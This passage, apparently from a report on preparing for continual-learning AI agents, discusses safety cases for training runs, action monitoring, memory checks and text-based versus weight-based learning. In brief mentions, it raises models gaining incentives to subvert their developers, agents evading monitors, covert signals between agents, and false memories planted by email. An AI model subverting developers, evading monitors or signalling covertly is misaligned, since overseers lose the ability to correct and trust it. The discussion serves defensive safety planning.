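OpenAI says the new assessments, which cover models in training and internal use, complement its safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases to decide whether to develop a model as well as whether to deploy it, and counted fine-tuning as development.

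A safety case for a training run could cover weight updates better than a test of one finished model could. The developer would have to argue that every checkpoint training could produce within stated limits would be safe enough, and specify what would stop the training. Apollo will assess the claim, among others, that training did not give a model incentives to subvert its developers. For live training, the developer would have to keep checking that claim as users' behaviour changed the rewards.

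### Two objections

The first objection is that continual learning is too unpredictable to prepare for. The wide range of forecasts in the survey of AI safety researchers partly supports this, but four of the six who answered one question thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most jobs would be a continual learner. Another respondent suggested that companies' internal agents might already share much of what they learn through code and skill files.

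A company can prepare for continual learning without knowing which of the three routes will come first. The shared safeguards are useful on all of them, and the company can delay most other spending until a trigger is met, when it will have better evidence. Preparing for a route that nobody has foreseen is harder. A record designed for text notes might be useless if agents began to share memories as lists of numbers that no person could read. Monitoring agents' actions would still work, so it is probably the best investment for a company that distrusts every forecast.

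The second objection is that good monitoring of actions makes the other safeguards unnecessary. A false note does no harm until the agent acts on it, and one monitor is simpler to maintain than separate defences for each route.

However, a monitor that blocks a payment leaves the false note in memory, and the agent may try again next month. Some harms, such as slightly worse advice to thousands of customers, involve no action that a monitor would flag as dangerous. One survey respondent warned that continual learning could make agents better at evading monitors. The vulnerabilities found at Anthropic and OpenAI show that their monitoring already had gaps.

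General tests have similar limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to make sure researchers could learn much from test results about a model outside the settings in which they had tested it. A second safeguard helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. If monitoring misses 20% of false payments and a memory check stops half of those, only 10% get through.

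### Whether to favour text-based learning

Some AI safety researchers want to influence which route developers choose. They propose that agents learn through text as far as possible, because people can read, edit and delete it. Ideally, an agent would have to take a visible step to save a memory, and would explain in words how it was using one.

They argue that an early lead for text memories over weight updates could last. Developers would build tools for sharing text memories and use the same memories to find faults. Switching to weight updates would mean giving up those tools, so weight updates would need to be much better to justify the switch.

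Written instructions could also replace some weight updates. In prompt optimisation, a second model reads an agent's answers and their scores, then writes better standing instructions, where people can read the lessons directly. The method doesn't yet perform as well as reinforcement learning on the weights, and one set of instructions may be too small to hold everything useful. A developer could still use it for the lessons that affect safety most and train the weights for the rest.

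For agents whose weights do change, one idea, still a research proposal, is to let the tested version take over whenever the updated version's wording departs too far from what the tested version would have written. This might teach the updated version to differ from the tested one only where its experience matters most.

Text is easier to inspect than weights but also easier to attack, since a stranger can plant a false note by email. One survey respondent pointed out that there could be too much text for people to review, so even blatant signals between agents might go unnoticed. Faults are also easier to trace and undo in text, but only if the developer has kept the shared record.

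Developers may also turn to weight training for better performance. It had an advantage on new puzzles in *Continual-ARC*, and if that advantage holds for ordinary work, a company that used only text could lose customers to one that trained weights.

Survey respondents generally doubted that safety researchers could steer the field in this way. One argued that a method would either turn out to be better or not, and that with so many people looking for it, a few safety researchers probably wouldn't change the outcome. The researchers changed their proposals substantially after the survey, so these doubts may not apply to the final version. They also acknowledge that work on safer learning could speed up progress on learning in general. They compare this risk with training on human feedback, which made models easier to steer but probably also sped up the development of dangerous abilities.

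Companies that buy or build on these models can favour learning through text in their own products without changing what the rest of the field does. The invoicing vendor could start with notes and skills, and switch to weight updates only if they did clearly better on its own invoices and its drift tests were ready. Most products on sale already learn through text, so for now the vendor would give up little by doing this.
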